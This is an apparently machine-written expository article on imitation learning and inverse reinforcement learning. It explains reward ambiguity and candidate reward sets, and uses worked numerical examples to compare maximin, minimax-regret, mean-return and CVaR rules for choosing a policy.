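# Training an imitation policy against a set of candidate reward functions

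## Why a reward inferred from demonstrations can lead to task failure

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers use it when they can perform a task but cannot write down a numerical objective for it, as with driving a car. Many methods first use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns points to situations and actions, from the examples. They then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train the program to collect as many points as it can. The inferred reward can fit the examples well and still cause the program to fail at the task.

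*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives a small example in which the task is to visit state 2 and state 6, each with probability at least 0.5, within five steps. The only choice that matters is between actions a1 and a2 at the start, and a successful policy takes a2 with a probability between 1/2 and 125/178 (about 0.70). Each possible reward is a weighted sum of a point for being in state 2 and a point for being in state 6. From the expert's demonstrations, a standard form of IRL puts all the weight on state 2. A policy that maximises this reward always takes a2 and reaches state 6 with probability below 0.25, so it fails half of the task even though it optimises the reward that best fits the demonstrations. Such a mismatch between the reward used in training and the intended task is called reward misspecification.

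### Policies, returns and visits

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the learner can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, that gives the learner's action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that came from the expert. The return of π under a reward function r is the expected total reward, where a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

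U_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

This sum runs in order of time, but one can also sort it by state and action. Let x_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t of a visit. This table of visits is the policy's occupancy measure. Each pair contributes its reward times its visits, so

U_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) · x_π(s, a).

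The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If a learner tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, its visits and its return are the averages of theirs. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) also shows that a policy can be recovered from visits. Dividing the visits to (s, a) by all visits to s gives the probability of a in s.

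Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward. A learner that matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly would therefore do as well as the expert without knowing the reward. In practice, the learner has a limited number of demonstrations, and it may have to work in an environment where the expert's occupancy measure is no longer the right one to match.

### From demonstrations to a policy

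The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, copies the expert's actions by using supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action taken in each demonstrated state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute its weakness to compounding error: one wrong action takes the learner to a state unlike those in the demonstrations, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. In their tests, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance on a simulated humanoid, but on an easier task called Reacher it needed fewer demonstrations than their proposed method.

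Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to copying the expert's path for a different reason. Highway traffic is different each time, so a driver who blindly repeats that path will soon hit something. The trade-off between speed, distance and lane carries over from one drive to the next, and a reward function expresses that trade-off. They therefore use IRL to infer a reward function, then reinforcement learning to learn a policy from it.

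IRL needs a criterion for a good reward. If U_r(E) is the average return of the demonstrations E, the maximum-margin criterion, as Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is to choose the r that maximises

U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π).

The subtracted term is the best return any policy can get under r. Sampling error aside, the difference cannot exceed zero, and it equals zero when the expert is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere also scores zero, so practical methods add further conditions. Abbeel and Ng restrict r to a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and compare the expert only with the policies found so far. Their algorithm picks the weights under which the expert's return exceeds that of every such policy by the widest margin, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds it to the list, and repeats until the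 margin is negligible. Some mixture of the listed policies then nearly matches the expert's feature totals. As Abbeel and Ng point out, the performance guarantee depends on this match, and the algorithm may never recover the expert's own weights.

Maximum-entropy IRL changes the comparison. It maximises

U_r(E) − max_π [ U_r(π) + H(π) ],

where H(π), the entropy, is the discounted total of the randomness in the policy's choices. With this bonus the best policy takes every action with some probability, and better actions exponentially more often, so an expert's occasional slip becomes improbable instead of impossible. The bonus also disposes of the zero reward. With two actions and γ = 0.9, tossing a fair coin at every step has entropy 10 × ln 2, about 6.9, so the zero reward scores −6.9. A reward that accounts for a purposeful expert scores closer to zero.

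Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) never completes a separate IRL stage. It trains a classifier, the discriminator D, to output values near 1 for the learner's state-action pairs and near 0 for the expert's. The learner's reward for a pair is −log D, so a pair with D = 0.9 earns about 0.1, while a pair with D = 0.1, which looks more like the expert's, earns about 2.3. Training alternates between running the policy, updating the discriminator on the new trajectories, and improving the policy with a small reinforcement learning step. This moves the learner's occupancy measure toward the expert's. Once the two match, the imitation has succeeded, but the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair. The final reward is therefore the same everywhere and cannot be used to teach the task again in another setting.

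### One behaviour, many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already treated degeneracy as the central difficulty, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions. How much this harms performance depends on which reward functions are in that set and where the learner will use them.

The zero reward is the crudest of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every action is optimal under it or any other constant reward. A learner trained on it may do anything, so it is useless even in the original environment.

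When a learner has a single reward r, multiplying r by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same in any environment. Scale does matter if there is an entropy bonus, because larger rewards outweigh the bonus and make the policy less random. It also matters when a learner weighs several rewards against each other. A shortfall of 1 point under r is a shortfall of 100 points under 100r, although the two rewards describe the same preferences.

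Potential shaping also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, though this is less obvious. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function on states that is zero where a run ends. In the discounted sum over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state and not on what the policy does. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount.

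Suppose a delivery robot at a junction earns 1 point for turning right, toward the customer, and nothing for turning left into a storeroom. Shaping adds a term to this reward, based on a potential of 10 for the storeroom and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Turning left then earns 9 points, but leaving the storeroom a step later loses 10, which is discounted to 9. The detour nets zero, so turning right is still better. In another building, the left turn leads straight outdoors and ends the run. If the learner recomputes the shaping term from the state the robot actually enters, turning left earns nothing and the shaping is still harmless. If it has stored the reward as one number per state and action, turning left still earns 9 points with no later penalty, so the robot turns left and never delivers the parcel.

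Cao and colleagues work out how much freedom of this kind an expert of the maximum-entropy type leaves. Write λ for the weight on the entropy bonus and T for the transition probabilities. Then for any function v on states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as its table of optimal values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries, of which the policy determines 300 and leaves 100 free. Setting v to zero leaves only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats as the trivial solution. That paper also proves that every reward in this family gives the right difference in return between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. The ambiguity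 is therefore harmless in the training environment. But the formula contains T, the training environment's transition probabilities, so a learner that uses the reward in another environment still relies on the old probabilities.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a more extreme result for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, and a spurious reward gives +100 for the first and −100 for the second. The average is zero, and many kinds of data would not reveal the error, however much was collected. If the chances in a new environment are 90 per cent for the first state and 10 per cent for the second, the same action is worth 80 points on average. With a suitable choice of spurious reward, the expected reward can take any value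 wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Not every method lets rewards vary with the next state, and the result applies only to those that do.

One kind of ambiguity arises when two features always occur together. Suppose an expert demonstrates a task by driving a cleaning robot to a charger, and every charger in the training building stands on a red tile. A reward for charging, a reward for red tiles and any mixture of the two all explain the demonstrations perfectly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this situation as behaviour that is optimal under both rewards. In that building, it doesn't matter which reward the robot learns. But suppose another building has a bare red tile 2 steps away and a charger on grey floor 5 steps away, and reaching either ends the run. With weight w on charging and 1 − w on red, and a discount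 factor of γ = 0.9, the charger is worth 0.59w and the tile 0.81(1 − w), so the robot goes to the charger only if w is above about 0.58. If an IRL method weighted the two features equally, the robot would go to the tile and end the run without charging.

More demonstrations from the first building would not help here, but demonstrations from a different building might. Cao and colleagues show that observing maximum-entropy experts optimize the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines that reward up to a constant.

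### Ambiguity, scarce data and a wrong model of the expert

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines ambiguity as the uncertainty about the reward that remains even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues propose that this ambiguity is acceptable if all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. An expert who always takes the best action may never enter whole regions of the environment. Even unlimited demonstrations then leave the reward in those regions almost unconstrained, except that it must not make entering them attractive.

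Having too few demonstrations causes a separate error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Abbeel and Ng bound the number of demonstrations sufficient for their algorithm. For two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 point when returns cannot exceed 10, and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1,750 demonstrations, and halving the tolerance quadruples it. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but real data sets are often tiny. Zhou and Li (2024) prove that a learner with only a few representative trajectories can, with high probability, have large regret under the expert's reward. Regret is the best attainable return minus the learned policy's return.

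The learner may also have the wrong model of the demonstrator. For instance, it may assume that people make near-optimal choices when they do not. More data of the same kind will not correct a wrong model.

A learner that doesn't know which reward is right can hedge. It keeps a candidate reward set, the reward functions it treats as possibly right, and looks for a policy that does acceptably under many of them rather than best under one. In the example with states 2 and 6, always taking a2 does well when the weight is on state 2 and badly when it is on state 6. Zhou and Li find that training against a wide enough set of weightings gives a policy that passes both halves of the task. Hedging only helps, though, if the candidates disagree about the choices that matter for the task. If every candidate for the cleaning robot put less than 0.58 of the weight on charging, they would all favour the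 red tile, and hedging among them would change nothing.

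## Rules for choosing one policy when several rewards are possible

A learner that hedges needs a rule for comparing policies that do well under different rewards. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, r1 with probability 0.8 and r2 with probability 0.2, and three policies worth considering.

| Policy | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
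| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

A is best if r1 is right, and C is best if r2 is right. B is never best, but it is always within 2 points of the best policy.

### Four rules

Here p_i is the probability of candidate r_i, U_i(π) is the return of policy π under r_i, and U_i* is the highest return any policy can get under r_i.

The **highest mean return** rule chooses the policy π that maximises Σ_i p_i U_i(π). The means are 8 for A, 6.8 for B and 3.2 for C, so the learner chooses A. Because the return is linear in the reward, this is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the single averaged reward Σ_i p_i r_i. A has the highest mean when r1's probability is above 1/2, B when it is between 2/7 and 1/2, and C when it is below 2/7.

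Under **maximin**, the learner chooses the policy π that maximises min_i U_i(π), the lowest return over the set. The lowest returns are 0, 2 and 3, so it chooses C.

**Minimax regret.** Choose the π that minimises max_i [U_i* − U_i(π)]. The largest regrets are 4, 2 and 7, so the learner chooses B.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** Choose the π with the highest average return over the worst fraction q of the probability. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that also works for a finite list of rewards. With q for the fraction, it is

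CVaR(π) = max_σ { σ − (1/q) Σ_i p_i · max(0, σ − U_i(π)) }.

The maximisation over σ (sigma) finds the return at which the worst fraction ends. For B with q = 0.3, the worst 30% consists of 0.2 from r2, with a return of 2, and 0.1 from r1, with a return of 8. The average is (0.4 + 0.8)/0.3 = 4. A scores 3.33 and C scores 3, so B scores highest. With q = 0.5, the scores for A, B and C are 6, 5.6 and 3, so A scores highest. With q = 0.2, they are 0, 2 and 3, so C scores highest.

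With q = 1, CVaR is the mean. When q is at most the probability of the least likely candidate, CVaR is the same as maximin. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes fractions of 10% or less as common. In this example, any such fraction gives the maximin choice.

### Changes of scale and offset

Multiplying r2 by 5 does not change the preferences it represents, but the returns under it become 0, 10 and 20. The largest regrets become 20 for A, 10 for B and 7 for C, so the minimax-regret choice changes from B to C.

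The other rules are sensitive to scale too. B's mean return rises to 8.4 and overtakes A's mean of 8. B's lowest return is now 8, so maximin now selects B instead of C.

Potential shaping can add 10 to every return under r2. Adding one point to r2 at every step does the same if the task never ends and γ = 0.9. The policies' lowest returns then become 10, 8 and 3, so maximin switches to A. Regret doesn't change, because the best return under r2 rises by the same 10 points as every other return. The mean return rises by 2 for every policy, so their ranking by mean return stays the same.

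| Rule | Original r2 | r2 multiplied by 5 | 10 added to r2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | A | B | A |
| Maximin | C | B | A |
| Minimax regret | B | C | B |
| CVaR, worst 30% | B | B | A |

The learner must fix the scale of every candidate reward before it applies any of the four rules. For maximin and CVaR of returns, it must also fix the offset. Measuring each return against a baseline removes the offset, and Brown and colleagues allow for this by applying CVaR to the policy's return minus the expert's.

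One could also remove the scale by dividing each regret by the gap between the best and worst attainable returns under that reward. The three policies would then have largest regrets of 1, 0.5 and 1, so the rule would choose B no matter what positive number multiplied r2. This assumes that complete failure is equally bad under every candidate reward, which is wrong if r1 is about arriving late and r2 is about hitting a pedestrian.

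Maximin and minimax regret do not use the probabilities of the candidate rewards. Lowering r2's probability from 0.2 to 0.001 would not change the policy chosen under either rule, so it is important to choose the candidate set carefully.

The choice under minimax regret also depends on which other policies are available. If we add a policy D that returns 0 under r1 and 12 under r2, in the original scale, the best return under r2 becomes 12, and the largest regrets are 12 for A, 10 for B, 8 for C and 10 for D. Adding D therefore makes the learner switch from B to C. Under the other three rules, a new policy can change the choice only if it is chosen itself.

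### Randomising between policies

The comparisons so far were between unmixed policies. A learner can also choose at random between two policies, with a set probability for each. Its expected regret and return are then weighted averages of the two policies' regrets and returns.

With r2 multiplied by 5, B has regrets of 2 and 10 and C has regrets of 7 and 0. Following B with probability 7/15 and C with probability 8/15 gives an expected regret of

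(7/15)·2 + (8/15)·7 = 14/3 under r1, and (7/15)·10 = 14/3 under r2.

The largest regret falls from 7 to about 4.67. Mixing policies can also raise the guaranteed return under maximin. In the original example, mixing 1/7 of B with 6/7 of C guarantees an expected return of about 3.71, compared with 3 for C alone.

The same thing happens when deciding whether to give a treatment of uncertain benefit. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the minimax-regret policy is deterministic when the sign of the effect is known, and randomises when the effect could be positive or negative. If the effect lies between −1 and +3, always treating has a maximum regret of 1 and never treating has a maximum regret of 3. Treating with probability 3/4 lowers the maximum expected regret to 0.75.

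The improvement is only in expectation. On any one run the learner follows either B or C, and if 5·r2 is the right reward, it has a 7/15 chance of losing 10 points. The average may be what matters for a robot that repeats a task many times, but it is much less clear that choosing at random offers any protection when an action is taken only once.

### The single reward behind a minimax-regret policy

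A minimax-regret policy is also optimal for one fixed average of the candidate rewards. To see why, put non-negative weights w_i on the candidates, summing to 1, and define the weighted regret

L(π, w) = Σ_i w_i [U_i* − U_i(π)].

A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when the term has all the weight. The largest regret of π is therefore max_w L(π, w), and the minimax-regret problem is min_π max_w L(π, w).

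L is linear in the weights. It is also linear in the occupancy measure of π, and when random policies are allowed, the possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded set that contains all its own averages. These are the conditions of the minimax theorem, which says that the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

min_π max_w L(π, w) = max_w min_π L(π, w).

Call this common value V, let π* be a policy that attains the left side, and let w* be weights that attain the right side. No weights give π* a weighted regret above V, so L(π*, w*) ≤ V. No policy has a weighted regret below V at w*, so L(π*, w*) ≥ V. Hence π* minimises the weighted regret at w*. But

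L(π, w*) = Σ_i w*_i U_i* − U_r̄(π), where r̄ = Σ_i w*_i r_i,

and the first term doesn't depend on π. Minimising L at w* is the same as maximising the return under the single reward r̄, so π* is optimal for r̄. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same exchange of minimum and maximum for a learner that doesn't know which of finitely many environments it is in.

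In the original example, with weight w on r1, the weighted regrets are 4(1 − w) for A, 2 for B and 7w for C. B has the lowest when w is between 2/7 and 1/2. At w = 0.4, the averaged reward gives returns of 4, 4.4 and 3.6, so ordinary reinforcement learning on 0.4·r1 + 0.6·r2 produces B without any hedging. No mixture improves on B, since at these weights every policy has a weighted regret of at least 2. The weight w isn't a belief about which reward is right. The learner assigns r1 a probability of 0.8, and a weight that high would not produce B.

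With r2 multiplied by 5, only w = 2/3 works, and the averaged reward then gives B and C the same return of 26/3. Every mixture of B and C is therefore optimal for the averaged reward, and an algorithm that optimises it may return any of them. The largest regret is 10 for all B and 7 for all C, and only the mixture with 7/15 of B reaches the minimum of 4.67.

When several policies are optimal for the same weighted average of the rewards, the choice between them can matter a lot. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a one-state example for maximin in which one action always earns 3 points under the first reward and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, repeating either action gives returns of 30 and 0, so the lowest return is 0. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected return of 15 under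 both rewards. All three policies are optimal for the equally weighted average reward. The paper adds a regularisation term so that its algorithm recovers the mixed policy.

At least in a fixed environment and without an entropy bonus, a policy trained on several rewards is therefore also optimal for a single reward, a weighted average of the candidates. It need not be optimal for any one candidate. In the example, r1 alone leads to A, r2 alone leads to C, and neither leads to B. The minimax calculation finds the weights, which nobody knows in advance, and chooses among the policies that tie at those weights. The weights depend on the transition probabilities, so an average that worked in one building may give a poor compromise in another.

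In the task with states 2 and 6, a successful policy must randomise between a1 and a2, and the way ties are broken can determine whether the chosen policy succeeds. Under any one weighting of the two states, the return is linear in the probability of a2, so it is best to always take a2, best to never take it, or every probability is equally good. A single reward can therefore make the successful policy optimal only by making every other probability of a2 optimal too. An entropy bonus could single out the successful policy, but the probabilities would then depend on the size of the bonus.

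By the same linearity, if r̄ is an average of candidates already in the set, the regret of any policy under r̄ is at most the corresponding average of its regrets under those candidates. Adding r̄ therefore never changes the minimax-regret choice. For example, a thousand candidates that are all averages of r1 and r2 provide no more of a hedge than r1 and r2 alone.

### Minimax regret with uncertain rewards

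Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier worked out how to compute minimax-regret policies when the reward is known only to lie in some set. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), they describe the set by linear constraints, such as a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state and action. The constraints can come from an expert's estimates, answers to questions, or inverse reinforcement learning.

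The computation is easy for a short list of candidates. It involves finding the optimal value U_i* for each candidate by ordinary planning, then solving a linear programme to find the occupancy measure x that minimises δ, subject to U_i* − Σ_{s,a} r_i(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ δ for every i. The computation is harder when the set is defined by bounds, because even though only the corners of the set matter, 50 separately bounded rewards give 2^50 corners, about 10^15.

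Regan and Boutilier's algorithm avoids listing every possible pair of a reward and a policy. It starts with a few rewards, each paired with a policy that is good under it, and finds the policy with the smallest regret against those pairs. It then searches the whole set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is larger than the policy's regret against the listed pairs, the algorithm adds the new reward and its best policy to the list and repeats. Otherwise it stops with an exact answer.

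Searching for the worst reward takes the most computation because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. In tests, the exact method was practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Maximin needed only two linear programmes.

In a later paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) credit Huan Xu and Shie Mannor with proving that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Regan and Boutilier reduce the computation by first listing the nondominated policies, those that are optimal for at least one reward in the set. The policy used to measure regret is always one of these.

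The number of policies to find depends mainly on how many independent numbers the reward contains. With two such numbers, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average count from about 3.5 to 11, and the time to find them all from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. With 64 states, going from two numbers to eight raised the count from about 2 to 6,116, and the time from about 1 second to 80,642 seconds (more than 22 hours). A partial list is often enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, finding 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%.

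Whether the learner may randomise also affects how hard the policy is to compute. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a maximin problem in which only a limited number of states can have rewards that differ from their expected values. An efficient algorithm already existed for the best randomised policy, but they show that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when only one final reward may differ. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimax regret is NP-hard for deterministic policies when both the rewards and the transition probabilities vary across a finite set.

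### For and against worst-case rules

The main attraction of minimax regret is its guarantee that, if the chosen policy has a largest regret of δ, no other policy would earn over δ more under any reward in the set. This guarantee doesn't require probabilities over the rewards. Maximin instead guarantees a minimum return, which is useful when returns have a meaningful common scale and falling below some level would be a disaster.

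Brown and colleagues object that maximin makes a learner too cautious, while the mean can make it too bold. Under maximin, for example, a learner may avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could conceivably be lava. They think the right amount of caution depends on the application: a car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a strange pattern on the floor poses much less risk to a vacuuming robot. In the example above, choosing C over B raises the lowest return by 1 point but lowers the return under the reward that is probably right by 5 points.

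Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that maximin also becomes absurd if the worst-case reward can be zero everywhere. If the zero reward is added to r1 and r2, the lowest return of A, B and C is 0, so maximin cannot choose between them. Minimax regret still selects B, because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward. Maximin's failure is a concern for imitation learning because the zero reward is consistent with any demonstrations.

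Regan and Boutilier tested the two rules in a system that asks a person questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the minimax regret version found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty remained, because the system asked mostly about rewards that could change the choice of policy. Its policies had much lower regret under the true reward than the maximin policies. After the first few questions, they even had higher guaranteed returns, because the better questions had ruled out more of the bad cases.

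These results are good evidence for using minimax regret to choose which questions to ask. They are weaker evidence against maximin as a rule for acting, because the experimenters drew the true rewards at random, so the worst case that maximin guards against would seldom have come up. Regan and Boutilier's follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, applied the method to a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as hand-washing. The method found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, using fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies at a time.

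Minimax regret is not always less conservative than maximin, though Lutz and colleagues, like most others, describe it that way. It is less conservative in the original example but not in the scaled one, where B returns 8 under the likelier reward and 10 under the other, while C returns 3 and 20. The unmixed minimax-regret choice is then C, which gives up 5 points under the likelier reward to avoid losing 10 under the other, so one candidate reward with exaggerated returns can dominate the decision. Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage and note that he suggested the rule without endorsing it.

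A designer who is unsure how much weight to give the worst case can look at the whole trade-off before choosing. For problems in which only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor compute every efficient compromise between performance under the expected rewards and performance under the worst ones. If r1 is the expected reward in the example and r2 is the worst case for A and B, moving from A to B loses 2 points under r1 and gains 2 under r2. Moving from B to C loses another 5 and gains only 2.

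## How the set of candidate rewards is built

The rules for choosing a policy take the candidate set as given, and adding or removing a single reward can change the choice. A designer usually builds the set by choosing a family of rewards and discarding those that fit the demonstrations poorly.

### Bounded weights on known features

The simplest way to build the set is to choose features that might matter and allow every weighting of them within fixed limits. For example, in the task with states 2 and 6, Zhou and Li give state 2 a weight ω between 0 and 1 and state 6 a weight of 1 − ω.

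This family requires no assumptions about how well the demonstrator performs, but it requires strong assumptions about the task. No other feature affects the reward, and visiting either state is never bad, because neither weight can be negative. Making the weights sum to 1 fixes the reward's scale. Every reward in the family is a weighted average of the rewards at ω = 0 and ω = 1, so those two alone would give the same minimax-regret policy.

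Zhou and Li then narrow the family by setting a threshold, δ, on the maximum-entropy IRL objective. The best-fitting reward, ω = 1, scores about 2.8. With δ close to 2.8, only weightings near ω = 1 remain, and the minimax-regret policy always takes a2 and fails. Lowering δ adds rewards with more weight on state 6, so the policy takes a2 less often, and for any δ below 1.1 it passes both halves of the task. (The later paper by Zhou and Li corrects the highest probability of a2 at which the policy succeeds from 125/178 to 125/188, about 0.66.) Lowering δ further does no harm here because the bounds on the weights exclude any reward that penalises state 2 or state 6.

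### Rewards that make the expert optimal

If the expert is optimal, the natural candidates are all the rewards under which it has zero regret, known as the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the idea to Ng and Russell (2000), where it is implicit. Metelli and colleagues defined the set explicitly in 2021. In 2022, Lindner and colleagues proposed AceIRL, an algorithm that estimates the set by exploring the environment.

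A reward r belongs to the set if there is a table of values v(s) such that

r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) v(s′) ≤ v(s) for every state and action,

with equality wherever the expert takes action a in state s. No action is then worth more than the expert's. In states that the expert never enters, only the inequality applies.

If the learner knows the expert's policy, hedging over this set has no benefit in the training environment. The expert has zero regret under every reward in the set. If the expert is deterministic, the set also includes a reward that gives 1 point for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for anything else. Only the expert's behaviour has zero regret under that reward, so minimising the maximum regret reproduces the expert's behaviour. The set becomes useful when the environment changes, because its rewards can then have different optimal policies.

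Estimating the set takes a lot of data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of samples, of order

H³SA(S + log(1/p)) / ε²,

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the accuracy and p the chance of failure. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the bound.

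*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses a one-step problem to show that the difficulty remains even when the features are known. In each of S states, the expert chooses between a1, which earns w points, and a2, which earns nothing. The weight w lies between −1 and 1 and is the same in every state. If the expert always takes a1, every w from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes a2 in one state and a1 in the rest, only w = 0 is feasible, which is the zero reward. A learner therefore has to observe the expert in every state, since any unseen state could be the exception. By the same logic, one mistake by a human demonstrator could remove every informative reward from the set.

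Lazzati and colleagues suggest grading how badly each reward fits by the expert's regret under it, instead of only accepting or rejecting the reward. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99 points, the cake 1 and the soup 0, while a second gives the cake 1 point and the others 0. Neither is feasible, but the expert's regret is 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

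### Demonstrators who are not optimal

A designer can allow for mistakes by the expert by keeping every reward under which the expert's regret is at most some tolerance U. In the one-step problem with an expert who always takes a1, Lazzati and colleagues show that the remaining weights range from −U to 1. The set therefore includes rewards under which a2 is better than a1 by at most U.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the feasible set to several imperfect demonstrators. The designer specifies an upper bound on each demonstrator's regret, and a reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator's regret under that reward is within their bound. The method doesn't require a model of how people make mistakes, but a bound that is too low can exclude the correct reward.

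Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs already visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted visits that fall outside those pairs. If 100 pairs have been visited and half of the new visits fall outside them, this result applies only if the bound is below 0.005. The threshold is so small partly because they require the rewards of all state-action pairs to sum to 1, which makes the average reward per pair small.

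Several poor demonstrators can together be informative if they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and otherwise took the ordinary route. If using that portal would greatly lower the return under some reward, its demonstrator has a large regret under that reward, so the bound excludes the reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average regret under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

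They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score arithmetic answers, using five demonstrators who were each correct with only one of five tools. The model scored the correct answer above a near miss in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

These experiments tested a single reward chosen from the set, so they are not evidence about policies hedged across the whole set. The choice of reward matters because a constant reward always satisfies the bounds. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse, such as random behaviour.

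### The threshold δ in PAGAR

PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, is Zhou and Li's method for training a policy against a candidate set. They begin with a count: a reward stays in the set if at most k policies do at least as well as the expert under it. Since there can be infinitely many policies, they replace the count in practice with a threshold on the IRL objective J:

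R_δ = { r : J(r) ≥ δ }.

The threshold δ cannot exceed δ*, the best score of any reward. At δ = δ*, only the rewards that ordinary IRL would choose remain. Lowering δ adds rewards that fit the demonstrations less well, which means trusting the demonstrator less.

The maximum-margin objective, J(r) = U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π), is the negative of the expert's regret. Apart from sampling error, it is never positive, so δ must be zero or negative. When δ = 0, R_δ is the feasible set.

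Adding and subtracting U_r(E) splits a policy's regret in two:

Regret(π, r) = max_π′ U_r(π′) − U_r(π) = [U_r(E) − U_r(π)] − J(r).

Regret is therefore the policy's shortfall from the expert minus J(r). The expert's own shortfall is zero, so its regret is −J(r), which is at most −δ for every reward in the set. Since a learner could copy the expert, the minimax-regret policy also has regret of at most −δ for every reward in the set.

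This policy's shortfall from the expert is therefore at most J(r) − δ, so the guarantee is weakest for the rewards that best explain the expert. With δ = −0.5, the policy must at least match the expert under a reward with J(r) = −0.5, but it may fall up to 0.5 points short under a reward for which the expert is optimal.

### Small rewards that reverse the task

Zhou and Li point out that no policy can do well under both r and −r. In the maximum-margin form, a threshold on J does not exclude such pairs from the candidate set. The argument below is not in their papers, but it uses only their definitions.

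Returns scale with the reward, so J(c·r) = c·J(r) for any positive number c. If J(r) = −4 and δ = −0.1, dividing r by 40 raises its score to −0.1, which is enough to enter the set. Whenever δ is negative and the family allows rewards to be scaled down freely, the set therefore contains a scaled-down copy of every reward in the family. If the family allows both signs, the set also contains a scaled-down copy of the expert's own reward with its sign reversed.

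Suppose returns under r run from 0 to 1 and the expert earns 1. Under −|δ|r, the best return is 0 and the expert earns −|δ|, so J = δ and this reward is just inside the set. If the set consists of r and −|δ|r, a policy that earns x under r has regrets of

1 − x under r, and |δ|x under −|δ|r.

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at

x = 1/(1 + |δ|).

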